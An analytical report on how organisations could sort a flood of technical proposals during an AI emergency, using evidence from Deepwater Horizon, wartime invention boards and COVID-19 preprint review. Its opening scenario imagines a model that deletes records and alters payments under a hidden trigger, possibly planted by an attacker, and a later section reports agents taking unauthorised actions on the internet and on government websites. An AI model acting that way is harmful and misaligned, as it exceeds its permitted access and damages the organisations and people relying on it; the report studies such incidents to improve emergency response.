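# Filtering expert advice under time pressure in an AI emergency

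## What an AI emergency is and what its advisers must sort

An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system is causing serious harm, or is about to, and people must decide what to do within hours to weeks. The cause may be unclear at first. Companies and governments can expect more advice from academics, rival firms, the public and their own engineers than they can examine before they have to act. Somebody has to choose which advice to read, which to test and which to pass on to the people in charge. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists and governments faced a similar problem.

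Unlike the legal definitions, this one includes a deadline. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main laws. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mostly by harm that has already happened. It gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules set when a company must report an incident to an authority, but not when an incident becomes an emergency. Industry has not settled that either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold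 at which a loss of human control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

A technical proposal is a suggested diagnosis, fix, test or protective measure from inside or outside the responding organisation. In emergency medicine, triage means sorting patients by urgency. Triage of proposals means deciding how much attention each should get, and how soon, when nobody can examine them all. Giving a proposal low priority does not mean judging it wrong. Some AI researchers use "triage" for an earlier step, sorting incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a scheme that sorts incidents into those to escalate, those to circulate as alerts and those to discard. Triage of proposals starts after somebody has decided that there is an emergency.

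Scientific journals filter research through peer review. An editor sends a paper to a few specialists, who check its methods and reasoning and recommend accepting it, asking for changes or rejecting it. This often takes weeks or months, and the reviewers seldom repeat the experiments. A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, usually after no more than a brief check by the website that hosts it. Preprints make research available sooner, but readers have to judge its quality themselves.

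### Five thousand proposals in three days

Suppose that a widely used AI model begins taking harmful actions in customers' systems. It deletes records in one system and alters payment instructions in another, but only under some condition that nobody has identified, and most of the time it works normally. Hospitals and banks use the model in their daily work, so switching it off would disrupt both. Within three days, 5,000 proposals arrive. One adviser blames a recent update to software that the model uses. Another wants to restore the model's previous version. A third suggests replaying the logged sessions with one tool disabled at a time, to see when the harm stops. A hospital engineer suggests leaving the model running but removing its permission to change patient records. Many of the other proposals restate these four.

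That is more than one proposal a minute, day and night. At ten minutes each, reading them all once takes about 830 hours, which would occupy twenty people for fourteen hours a day over all three days. The people best able to judge the proposals are also the ones looking for the fault, so reading takes time away from their search. Any promising diagnosis must then be tested, which takes longer than reading it.

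Waiting also does harm, and there is no safe default while the experts read. A model left on goes on doing damage, but switching it off forces the hospitals and banks to manage without it. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked computers and demanded a ransom, gives some idea of the harm a shutdown can do. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank Chatham House, recounts how some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time.

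A filter can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a useless or harmful proposal that gets through. For example, the team might spend a day restoring the previous version of the model and find the same fault in it. A false reject is a useful proposal turned away, such as a three-line message from an unknown sender who happens to have found the triggering condition. Making the filter stricter reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. How strict it should be depends partly on the base rate, the share of all submissions that are useful. False accepts are easier to notice because they usually come to light when the test fails, while a wrongly rejected proposal sits unread in a folder. The people who run a filter therefore regularly see evidence for making it stricter and hardly any for loosening it.

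In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes much the same pressure on the thresholds meant to trigger emergency action. False alarms reduce trust and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed signals let harm accumulate undetected.

WannaCry also shows why a responder cannot ignore outsiders. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues relate that by that evening an independent security researcher had stopped its spread by buying an internet domain name, which required nobody's permission. In the case of the faulty model, however, only the developer can make changes, so an outsider with the right answer must first get it past the filter.

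### Who decides, and what each can see

The developer sees the most, because it holds the model, the history of recent changes and at least some logs of what the model did. It can also restrict the model, restore an earlier version or switch it off. But it cannot see what happens outside its own systems. Gomez and colleagues point to incidents in which a developer observes the triggering event but not the harm that follows elsewhere. Automated monitoring does not solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of the incidents. The developer also has an interest in which explanation is accepted. Its staff may be ranking proposals that blame a customer's settings alongside proposals that blame the company's own training methods, and the former are more welcome.

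A lead ministry, the department a government puts in charge, is better placed to learn which hospitals can go back to paper and how long the banks can work by hand, but it knows little about the model. It may also be unclear which ministry should lead. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026) warns that Australia could fall back on its arrangements for cyber incidents, which cover threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. An AI system that escapes its operator's control may do harm without any break-in, and under the cyber plan the government would then bring in the wrong people. The article also asks governments to settle beforehand who can authorise what, and to learn the downstream effects of restricting an AI system inside an essential service. What a ministry may order differs from country to country.

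The science adviser turns expert opinion into advice for ministers, in Britain with the help of a committee called SAGE. The adviser sees neither the logs nor the wards and depends on what others pass on. If the first sort of the 5,000 proposals wrongly rejects one, the adviser has almost no way to correct the error, because the proposal never reaches them.

That leaves the AI institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, their agreements with developers give them access that other institutions lack, so an institute is the most likely body to check a developer's account independently. Wilkinson and colleagues also urge governments to give the institutes a formal mandate in a crisis that goes beyond advice and monitoring. Without one, an institute could conclude that the hospital engineer is right but have no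 power to make anyone act.

The engineer's proposal shows why the split matters. The developer may see it as a small change of settings, while the ministry may expect thousands of clerks to have to type records by hand. An institute with access could test whether the harm stops. Each would have a reason for ranking the idea differently.

### Why the evidence comes from a pandemic

COVID-19 is the best available comparison because it posed the same basic problem as an AI emergency. The harm was spreading, its mechanism was partly unknown, governments had to act within days or weeks, and researchers produced claims faster than anyone could check them. Large trials also later showed which treatments worked, so researchers can now check whether the early filters picked the right ones. No AI incident so far has left a comparable record.

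Writers on AI emergencies have borrowed from public health for some time. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, used pandemic planning as a model, along with counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, because it prepares for threats whose nature and timing are uncertain. However, Wilkinson and colleagues call the global response to the pandemic improvised, and they blame much of the failure to coordinate on disputes over the origin of the virus and the politicising of expertise. Coordination could easily fail for the same reasons in an AI emergency with an unclear cause.

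The comparison is weakest on access to evidence. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, so laboratories anywhere could start work on it. Companies hold most of the information about AI failures, as Wilkinson and colleagues note. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described as unusual. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) used the status page of Anthropic, which makes Claude, to reconstruct what happened there. Anthropic opened an investigation at 13:26 UTC, had identified the cause by 13:41 and closed the incident at 16:23. By the next day none of the three companies had publicly named a cause. An outsider who wanted to help during the outage could only have guessed at it. If the developer of the faulty model discloses as little, many of the 5,000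 proposals will also be guesses, even some from very able people.

Speed is another difference. A ten-day review was fast for a medical paper but could be useless against something that spreads like WannaCry. Mengesha argues that AI governance has little room for the learning by doing that shaped older safety regimes, because response times are shorter and the harm is more severe. However, an engineer with the right logs may be able to test a diagnosis of the faulty model in an afternoon, whereas a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or die. Methods from the pandemic may therefore be too slow at the reading stage and allow more time than necessary for testing.

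Publishing proposals also carries a different risk in an AI emergency. Pandemic researchers could post most treatment ideas for everyone to criticise, and open criticism caught errors. In an AI emergency, a correct diagnosis identifies the condition that makes the model do harm, and anyone who reads it can create that condition on purpose. The best proposal may therefore be the most dangerous to publish, which rules out the easiest way to have many people check it.

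Lastly, someone may want the filter to fail. An attacker who planted the fault in the model can also submit a plausible fix that leaves it in place, or submit a few thousand bad proposals to make the good ones hard to find. COVID-19 attracted fraud and self-promotion, but nobody controlled the virus while also proposing treatments for it. We can therefore learn very little from pandemic evidence on honest error about how well a filter would work against such an attacker.

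### How ready anyone is

Parts of the imagined case have already happened. In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily halted some training after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic had earlier said that it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). In October, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reported that the company had disclosed unintended actions by Claude against outside organisations and that the White House had directed AI firms to secure their systems. Because no hospital depends on a training run, pausing one is a much easier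 decision than the one above.

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios on 9 October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable; Anthropic declined to comment. Many unnamed industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. This is opinion, though from people with an unusually close view. The planning that Curi describes is mainly about briefing members of Congress and shaping the laws that would follow, and does not include sorting technical advice.

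Governments have begun to include AI in their emergency plans. China's national plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and a year later The Strategist described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of countries, now checks whether a government's emergency plan covers AI and whether the government has held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024.

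*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a small pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), is the most systematic attempt to work out what governments would need in an AI emergency. Capability-based planning, a method from defence, starts from what a government must be able to do across many possible crises, not just the most likely one. The team wrote a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. They then assessed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether it was needed, whether a competent government could improvise it, whether anything could replace it, and how much good and harm it would do.

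The team judged that a government could not count on improvising twelve of the thirteen capabilities they assessed, and some loss-of-control scenarios needed twelve capabilities at once. They covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rated each at most twice and did the rating themselves, and they call the results preliminary and underpowered. They mainly advise governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which takes little enough effort to be worth doing even if the ratings are well off. The full exercise would take thousands of expert judgements, and the team ran out of person-hours after thirteen capabilities even though they had no emergency to deal with at the time.

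## Ideas from the public and from volunteers

Organisations in several earlier emergencies asked the public for ideas and kept some count of the results. Their records are the best available guide to what share of ideas would be useful in a set like the imagined case's 5,000 proposals. That share was low in nearly every emergency, but the figure depends on what people counted as useful, and some of the counts are less precise than they appear.

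### The Deepwater Horizon oil spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig left a BP well leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. Within a week BP appealed for ideas, and thousands arrived from around the world.

The responders in 2010 already had a method for sorting offers. *During the Chaos of Oil Spills, Seeking a System to Test Potential Solutions* (2016), an account by NOAA, the US ocean agency, traces it to a 1994 spill off Puerto Rico, where vendors turned up at the command post with products they said would fix everything. Officials at earlier spills had ignored some such offers, tested some and used others, with no consistent rule. The responders in Puerto Rico set up a group to catalogue and evaluate the products, and a few years later several agencies turned the practice into a standard procedure, the Alternative Response Tools Evaluation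 System. In 2010, BP's incident commander complained at a morning meeting that he could not keep up with the offers, and Ed Levine of NOAA, who had helped write the procedure, raised his hand. At first one person recorded submissions from phone calls and emails, but the job soon needed a special unit with staff from the Coast Guard and California's spill office.

Each submission went through four steps. Staff logged it in a database and marked it as an idea for the well or for the oil. They then checked whether anyone had already considered it. About 50 specialists in fields such as bioremediation and mechanical engineering reviewed the remaining ideas, according to Mascarelli's news report from that summer, *Tapping the crowd for technologies*. Finally, a test team field-tested the highest-ranked ideas and recommended for or against them. People could check on a website whether the responders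 had decided to archive, test or use their submissions.

BP also kept a separate database of existing products, services and equipment, which grew to more than 57,000 entries. An offer of ordinary pumps, for example, went there instead of taking up a reviewer's time, and BP's logistics staff could search the database when they ran short. Influential people sent ideas straight to the commanders, and residents brought them to open meetings in the Louisiana parishes, but staff entered these in the main database for scoring like the rest. The Coast Guard ran its own programme for outside ideas alongside BP's, and liaison officers linked the two.

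People sent in about 123,000 ideas, 80,000 for the well and 43,000 for the oil. Of the oil ideas, 470 (about 1.1%) made the first cut and 100 (0.23%) got a formal evaluation or a field test. NOAA's account makes it look as if the 470 and the 100 came from all 123,000 ideas, but the breakdown in *Alternative Response Technologies*, by Cortez (2012), who managed the programme's technical side for BP, shows that they came from the oil ideas alone.

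Sources differ on the last count. *Alternative Response Technologies* (Cortez and Rowe, 2012), which Cortez wrote with a BP colleague, lists at least 45 successes that the team recommended for use as needed, while NOAA counts about 30 that responders used. Both figures can be right, since one counts recommendations and the other counts use. Some of the 45 did not come from the public. The Coast Guard's research centre supplied a sonar, and General Motors worked with BP to turn used boom, the floating barrier that holds back oil, into car parts. About one in a thousand of the public's ideas, or slightly fewer, therefore led to a recommended tool.

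The early steps raised the share of good ideas from about one in a thousand to two in five. In an interim count from 2010, the responders' slides *Alternative Response Technologies Evaluation System* list 56 technologies that the team had tested in the field, of which it recommended 23 and rejected 33. These figures don't show how many good ideas the team wrongly rejected along the way.

Many of the successful ideas were tools from other trades. The Sand Shark, which cleaned a mile of beach a day, began as a road-building machine. A car-wash design became the Boom Blaster, which cleaned 600 feet of boom an hour. A distributor of industrial lawn mowers in Illinois saw large sand cleaners on the news and realised that the company's small machine could reach places the large ones could not. The failures included human hair, feathers, pool noodles and a converted supertanker called the A Whale,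 which was supposed to skim oil through slits in its bow.

All 45 tools on BP's list find, collect or clean up oil, or deal with the waste, and none stops a well. One likely reason is that people could see dirty beaches on television, but hardly anyone outside BP knew what was on the seabed. Dwayne Spradlin ran InnoCentive, a company that puts technical problems to some 200,000 solvers. He told Mascarelli that most of them had to go on "huge fishing expeditions" to work out how the equipment there fitted together. Spradlin also accused BP of running a closed process that favoured finished products from vendors, which Cortez denied. InnoCentive had an interest in the matter because BP had turned down its services, but the complaint about information is hard to dismiss. In the case of the faulty AI model, the hospital engineer is in the same position as the mower distributor. The engineer knows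 the ward and can suggest a way to protect it, but knows no more about the fault than InnoCentive's solvers knew about the well.

The programme was also slow by the standard of an AI emergency. About ten weeks after the explosion, BP had received more than 116,500 submissions and was considering over 300 for field tests, but it had tested or begun to evaluate only just over 20. Part of the delay came from outside the programme. *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development*, a draft paper by the staff of the national commission on the spill, describes a rule that ships may return water to the sea only if it is 99.9985% free of oil. Some of the new separating equipment could not meet that standard. The official directing the response waived the rule for the A Whale, but its owners still blamed the rule for delaying them. An outside fix for an AI system could be delayed in the same way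 if it breaks a hospital's or a bank's safety rules, and somebody would need the authority to waive them.

### The inventions boards of two world wars

The US Navy set up the Naval Consulting Board in 1915, with Thomas Edison as its head. Until then, the Navy had passed inventions from the public to its bureaus, which were too busy with routine work to give them much attention. After the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Board's office handled up to 600 letters a day.

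Sources differ by a factor of ten on how many ideas the Naval Consulting Board received. The official history, Scott's *Naval Consulting Board of the United States* (1920), gives 110,000 for the Board and the Navy Department together, while the National Park Service's *Thomas Edison and Military Preparedness* gives about 11,000. The smaller figure must be wrong, because Scott used an index of about 30,000 submissions to break them down by subject.

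Another often-repeated number is doubtful. Scott writes that approximately 110 ideas were good enough to go to the Board's expert committees, and IEEE-USA InSight, an engineering magazine, describes the same 110 as worthy of development. But Scott also admits that there were no statistics, only an estimate that no more than one idea in a thousand was worth sending on. A thousandth of 110,000 is 110, so the figure was probably calculated from this estimate. It is more certain that the Navy put only one device into production.

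The only idea to reach production was the Ruggles orientator, a pilot's seat inside three motor-driven rings that could turn a trainee in any direction to get them used to spins and dives. W. Guy Ruggles had already shown the idea to many people without convincing them. An ordinary submission to the Board went from a junior examiner to a senior one, then to a committee chairman, to each member of the committee and, if it needed money, to a vote of the full Board. For Ruggles, the Board instead appointed its secretary as a committee of one, with power to act and develop the device. His idea therefore skipped most of the usual review, though one case proves little.

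Scott reports that, in a sample of the submissions, about 75% were amateur attempts by people who had done no experiments and knew only some of the facts. The other 25% had some merit, but 16% of the total were already known or no better than existing devices, and 7% were impracticable. Only 1% appeared to come from "crazy persons". The typical sender was sane, patriotic and badly informed. Many proposed nets or plates to protect ships without knowing how much these would slow a ship down, or suggested magnets that could not have worked at the required distance.

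The same ideas also came in repeatedly. When newspapers reported that a submarine had sunk a merchant ship, the examiners learned to expect more proposals for nets and plates within days, because people had read the same news and thought of the same solution first. This should happen in an AI emergency too, so grouping duplicates is the easiest way to reduce the number of ideas to review.

The Board tried to improve the suggestions it received by publishing three bulletins on submarines and aircraft. These reduced the number of worthless suggestions but raised the average quality only slightly. Fuller information might have helped more, but Scott recognized that anything confidential the Board told inventors could reach the enemy. A developer deciding whether to publish details of a dangerous fault would face the same problem, since details that help people suggest fixes could also reach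 those who would exploit the fault.

At first the Board gave inventors specific reasons for each rejection, but it stopped because so many wrote back to argue. Inventors who came to the office and talked to an examiner were easier to persuade, and many laughed and left. The oil spill team also gave feedback and found that it earned trust. Feedback may have worked better there because people could look up a decision on the team's website without starting a correspondence.

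The United States tried again in 1940 with the National Inventors Council. According to Time magazine, the Council examined 29,300 inventions in its first months, including a harness for seals to tow torpedoes and a nozzle to paint railway lines black so that bombers could not see them. By late in the war, it had received 200,000. *Have You Any Ideas for 'Secret Weapons'?*, a newspaper feature that passed on the Council's appeal for more, reports that 100 letters a day described torpedo nets at the height of the submarine threat.

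The Council also had successes, including a small, long-lasting battery for walkie-talkies and a mirror with which airmen down at sea could signal to a pilot up to ten miles away. A sergeant, Lauren Elkins, designed a better field kitchen and tested it on manoeuvres before sending it in, and the Army's quartermasters accepted it within 24 hours. A proposal that arrives already tested is much quicker to judge. The Council's overall yield is hard to work out from its own files. *The Mystery of the Classified and Missing National Inventors Council (NIC) Files* reports that when Cavicchi looked for them in 2003, the government still kept them classified, and parts had gone missing or been destroyed by officials.

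### How low the base rate is

Scott also gives figures for the US Army and for France in the First World War, and a similar count exists for Australia in the Second World War.

| Programme | Ideas received | Passed an early screen | Last recorded stage | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, ideas about oil | 43,000 | 470 | 45 recommended | 1 in 960 |
| US Naval Consulting Board | 110,000 | about 110 (estimate) | 1 produced | 1 in 110,000 |
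| US Army, First World War | 25,000 | no figure | 25 "of value" | 1 in 1,000 |
| France, from November 1915 | 35,313 | 1,654 | 781 ready to apply | 1 in 45 |
| Australian Army, Second World War | 27,000 | no figure | 127 accepted | 1 in 210 |

The yields differ so much partly because the programmes counted inventions at different stages. French officials counted inventions they judged fit for immediate use and passed to the technical bureaus, while the American figure of one includes only devices that went into production. Scott also thought the French ideas were better, and credited the country's large standing armies and munitions factories. The French inventions service also had good facilities for study and experiment, while the Naval Consulting Board had no laboratory of its own, so the Board's yield partly reflects how little it could develop.

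These are also counts of the ideas reviewers accepted, not of the ideas that were useful. A wrongly rejected idea lowers the recorded yield as much as a bad one does. Duplicates lower it further, because a thousand letters about torpedo nets count as a thousand failures even though they contain one failed idea.

If one in a thousand of the 5,000 proposals about the faulty model were useful, there would be five useful ones. At the French rate there would be about 110, and at the Naval Consulting Board's rate probably none. Between five and a few dozen seems a reasonable guess, because some senders will be members of the public and others will be engineers who know such systems well. When so small a share of the proposals is useful, even a fairly accurate screen passes more bad ones than good ones.

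### Volunteers in the pandemic

Many volunteers during COVID-19 offered their time rather than an idea. Someone has to match such volunteers to tasks, which is a different job from judging proposals.

In March 2020 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked scientists with modelling skills to help the epidemiologists who were advising the government. Well over a thousand people responded to the scheme, which was called Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic, or RAMP. An epidemiologist who takes on a volunteer has to explain the data and the model and then check the work, and few had time for that in the spring of 2020. RAMP therefore set up some projects of its own. It also had a group of volunteers read the many new modelling papers and pick out those that deserved the advisers' attention.

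Crowdfight, which a few scientists started in the same month, worked in the opposite direction. A researcher working on COVID-19 sent in a specific request, such as a literature search or advice on a laboratory technique, and coordinators looked for a suitable person among tens of thousands of volunteers. Volunteers far outnumbered requests, so most could expect to wait, but signing up took only a few minutes and nobody had to read an idea from each volunteer. A developer with a faulty model could likewise ask for someone who knows a particular hospital system instead of reading whatever outsiders send in.

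Also in March 2020, the British government asked for finished ventilators, and thousands of firms offered to help. Officials published a specification and backed several designs at once as insurance against a shortage, knowing that most would fail. They then dropped designs as tests went badly or as doctors learned what patients needed. By July the main industrial consortium had delivered more than 13,000 machines. Nearly all were versions of equipment from two established medical manufacturers, Penlon and Smiths, and larger engineering firms helped to build them in quantity. New designs from famous companies, including Dyson, never reached patients. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, put the programme's cost at £277 million. Outside firms contributed mainly by making a known product faster, much as the best beach cleaners came from people who already built something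 similar.

### Open calls for AI safety research

Reviewers of open calls in AI safety have found worthwhile ideas far more often than the Navy's examiners did. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small American non-profit, ran a prize contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes, about one for every six entries, and gave honourable mentions to another 24, paying $274,000 in total. The Center was paying for promising ideas, so a prize did not mean that an entry had solved the problem.

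The contest was designed to produce that result. The Center had first published a long report that set out the problem and explained why each of the obvious solutions failed. Entrants had to offer something that survived those objections. In 1920, Scott had similarly wanted inventors to know what others had already tried, what the difficulties were and what an answer would have to achieve. Entrants also had weeks to read and think. Many of them still arrived at similar ideas, and the Center sorted the better entries into a few groups, each with its own typical objection.

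The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with partners and an initial £15 million, works in a similar way. It publishes a list of research problems and offers grants of up to £1 million for proposals to work on them. A serious application takes days to write, which discourages people with nothing to offer. Applicants also risk their reputations with a funder they may need again. But in an emergency, anyone can send a message in two minutes for free, and AI tools now make even long, technical messages easy to write. Fast funding schemes in the pandemic, such as Fast Grants and RADx, fall between the two.

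The prize contest's rate of one useful proposal in six is therefore not a reliable guide to what a developer would receive during an AI emergency. The contest does suggest that a developer could publish what it has already ruled out on the first day. In the imagined case, a notice that restoring the previous version had not stopped the harm would make hundreds of proposals unnecessary and reveal much less than a description of the suspected trigger.

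### Whether a low yield makes a call worthless

Asking the public can be worthwhile even if only one idea in a thousand is useful, because reading the ideas takes little effort compared with what a good one can be worth. At ten minutes each, the 43,000 ideas about oil would take roughly 7,200 hours to read once, or about 160 hours for each of the 45 recommended tools. That is a month's work for one person per tool, and BP ordered at least twenty units of one beach cleaner, developed by the mayor of Gulf Shores, Alabama. Testing takes more work, but only a few ideas get that far. If one proposal in 5,000 identifies the condition that makes the faulty model do harm, reading all of them is worth the effort, provided that somebody reaches that proposal in time.

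The person reading the suggestions also has to be someone who is not needed elsewhere. If the few engineers who understand the model cannot both read suggestions and look for the fault, they should look for the fault. Scott reports that the Naval Consulting Board's British counterpart ranked suggestions from the public third among its tasks, after assigning scientists to definite naval problems and encouraging promising research. In the United States, the public's 110,000 ideas produced one device, while a laboratory that the Board sponsored at Nahant, Massachusetts, developed a working submarine detector with researchers from General Electric and other companies.

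People send ideas even when nobody asks for them, so an organisation still has to choose how to handle them. Vendors went to the command post in Puerto Rico uninvited, and inventors wrote to the Navy's bureaus before the Naval Consulting Board existed. The responders in the Gulf said one benefit of their system was that a single point of contact took this load off the operations and logistics staff. That helps even if none of the ideas is good, but it helps less if the organisation advertises heavily, because publicity brings in more ideas to process. Scott notes that articles about the board greatly increased its mail. A developer could reasonably open a channel for proposals and tell people where it is, without campaigning for more of them.

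The people who staff such a channel need some protection from its contents. Scott observed that everyone who examined inventions, civilian or officer, soon became negative about all of them. He could not decide whether this was due to natural conservatism or the poor quality of the material. He suggested that one group should only grade submissions, so that the people who developed the best ones would never see the rest and could stay hopeful. For ideas from within the service, he also wanted a clerk to replace names with numbers, so that examiners could not tell whether a suggestion came from a ship's captain or a sailor.

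## Pandemic papers and rapid peer review

The pandemic papers came mostly from trained researchers, whereas most of the people who wrote to the Navy were amateurs. Scientific journals already filtered researchers' work through peer review, but that normally takes months, and journals had never received so many papers on one subject at once. Publishers and volunteers tried several ways of reviewing faster and measured enough of the results for us to judge which ones helped.

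### The number of papers

*The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers had released more than 19,000 papers on COVID-19 by the end of April 2020, about 35% of them preprints. By the end of October the total had passed 125,000, including 30,260 preprints. That is about 400 papers a day for ten months. At ten minutes a paper, one person working full time would need about ten years to read them all.

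Later counts vary with the period and with what counted as a paper. Waltman, Pinfield and colleagues (2021), in *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis*, estimated that 150,000 peer-reviewed works and 40,000 preprints appeared between January 2020 and April 2021. To exclude editorials and news items, they left out anything without an abstract. Science's *No revolution*, a news article from later in 2021, puts the total at more than 530,000. It quotes Vincent Larivière, who studies scholarly publishing at the University of Montreal: "Everyone had to have their COVID moment and write something."

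Fraser and colleagues found 78 preprints about Zika and ten about Ebola on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, over the whole of those epidemics. In the first ten months of COVID-19, bioRxiv and its medical sister site medRxiv received 10,232 preprints about the disease. Of the researchers who wrote them, 85% had never posted a preprint on either site before, but most were working fairly close to their own subject. An evolutionary biologist might move to microbiology, for example.

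Decision-makers got the papers too. In January 2020 the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, issued a statement on sharing research, which 160 organisations signed. Journals agreed to send relevant papers to the World Health Organization (WHO) as soon as authors submitted them. Waltman and colleagues report that the publisher Hindawi did so until the WHO, inundated, asked it to stop. Springer Nature and the WHO agreed to end the practice in November. Nobody had sorted the papers before sending them on. In an AI emergency, a rule that every company and university must forward its ideas to the lead ministry would inundate the ministry in the same way.

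### Preprints were a small part of the problem

Preprints, which anyone could post after a few basic checks, can't be blamed for all the bad science of 2020. Roughly nineteen out of twenty journal articles never went through a preprint server, so their faults had other causes. Waltman and colleagues found preprints for only about 5% of the peer-reviewed works on COVID-19, and they thought the true share was only a little higher. Levchenko, Parkin and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*, estimated the share at 2–7% for journal articles published from 2020 to 2023.

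Preprints were about a fifth of the COVID-19 research people could read, with 40,000 preprints and 150,000 peer-reviewed works. They mattered more at the beginning, when there was little else. Levchenko and colleagues found that preprints made up over 30% of COVID-19 research in the first two months. An AI emergency may be over in less than two months, in which case nearly everything its advisers read would be unreviewed.

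Preprints also attracted attention out of proportion to their numbers. Fraser and colleagues found that 29% of COVID-19 preprints on the two servers appeared in at least one news article, compared with 1% of other preprints. Of 81 policy documents from three official bodies, 52 cited at least one preprint, though preprints usually made up less than a fifth of the references. The fourth most tweeted COVID-19 preprint claimed that the virus shared suspicious features with HIV. It drew 129 comments on the server, many from critics, and its authors withdrew it within three days.

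In other cases, waiting for peer review would have done harm. In June 2020 a preprint reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients, and doctors began using it almost at once. Similar data took another three weeks to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, according to Science.

### How much papers change in review

If peer review corrects serious errors, the published version of a paper should often differ from the preprint. Several teams have checked. In the largest comparison, Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, followed 1,399 preprints that first appeared on medRxiv in September 2020. Two years later, journals had published 77% of them, after a median of six months. The team then compared both versions of 547 clinical studies, just over half of them about COVID-19. The two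 versions drew the same conclusion in 96% of cases and gave exactly the same main numerical results in 81%. Where the numbers differed, they usually still pointed the same way. (One member of the team was a co-founder of medRxiv.)

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the versions that journals had published by the end of April 2020. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the others. The new conclusion contradicted the old one in only one of the 184.

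Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, were more stable between preprint and publication. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 152 trial preprints from 2021, of which journals later published 119. Over half of the published versions differed from their preprints in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions, but the main conclusion changed in only two.

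The least reassuring figures come from *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*. Among 139 studies with more than one version, 45% changed in some respect and 21% had an important change in their results, meaning that the estimated effect moved by at least a tenth or the result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But these figures include changes from one preprint version to the next, so authors made some of the corrections themselves, perhaps after readers had written to them.

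All these comparisons share two weaknesses. They reveal little about papers that no journal published, some of which reviewers may have stopped for good reason. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, a study of COVID-19 trials, acknowledges this limit, although its unpublished trials had broadly similar characteristics to the rest. The comparisons also measure how much papers changed rather than whether they were accurate, so they can't detect errors that reviewers missed.

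The result is still useful to someone with a deadline. A decision-maker who read the September 2020 preprints would have seen nearly the same conclusions as one who waited six months for the journals. One who doubted a preprint would have done better to spend those months testing its claim than waiting.

### COVID-19 papers compared with other papers

A second group of studies examined whether journals lowered their standards. In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021) matched each of 539 clinical papers on COVID-19 from before mid-May 2020 with a paper of the same design that the same journal had published a year earlier. They scored both sets with standard checklists. Case series, which describe a group of patients without a comparison group, averaged 3.3 out of 5, against 4.3 for the earlier papers. Cohort studies, which follow groups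 of people over time, averaged 5.8 out of 8, against 7.1.

Some of this gap was unavoidable. One criterion on the checklist for case series is that the researchers followed their patients for long enough. Among the COVID-19 papers, 57% met it, compared with 97% of the older papers, but nobody in May 2020 could have followed COVID-19 patients for a year. That criterion accounts for about two fifths of the difference in the case series scores. The rest comes from things the researchers had more control over, such as how they selected patients and how fully they described them.

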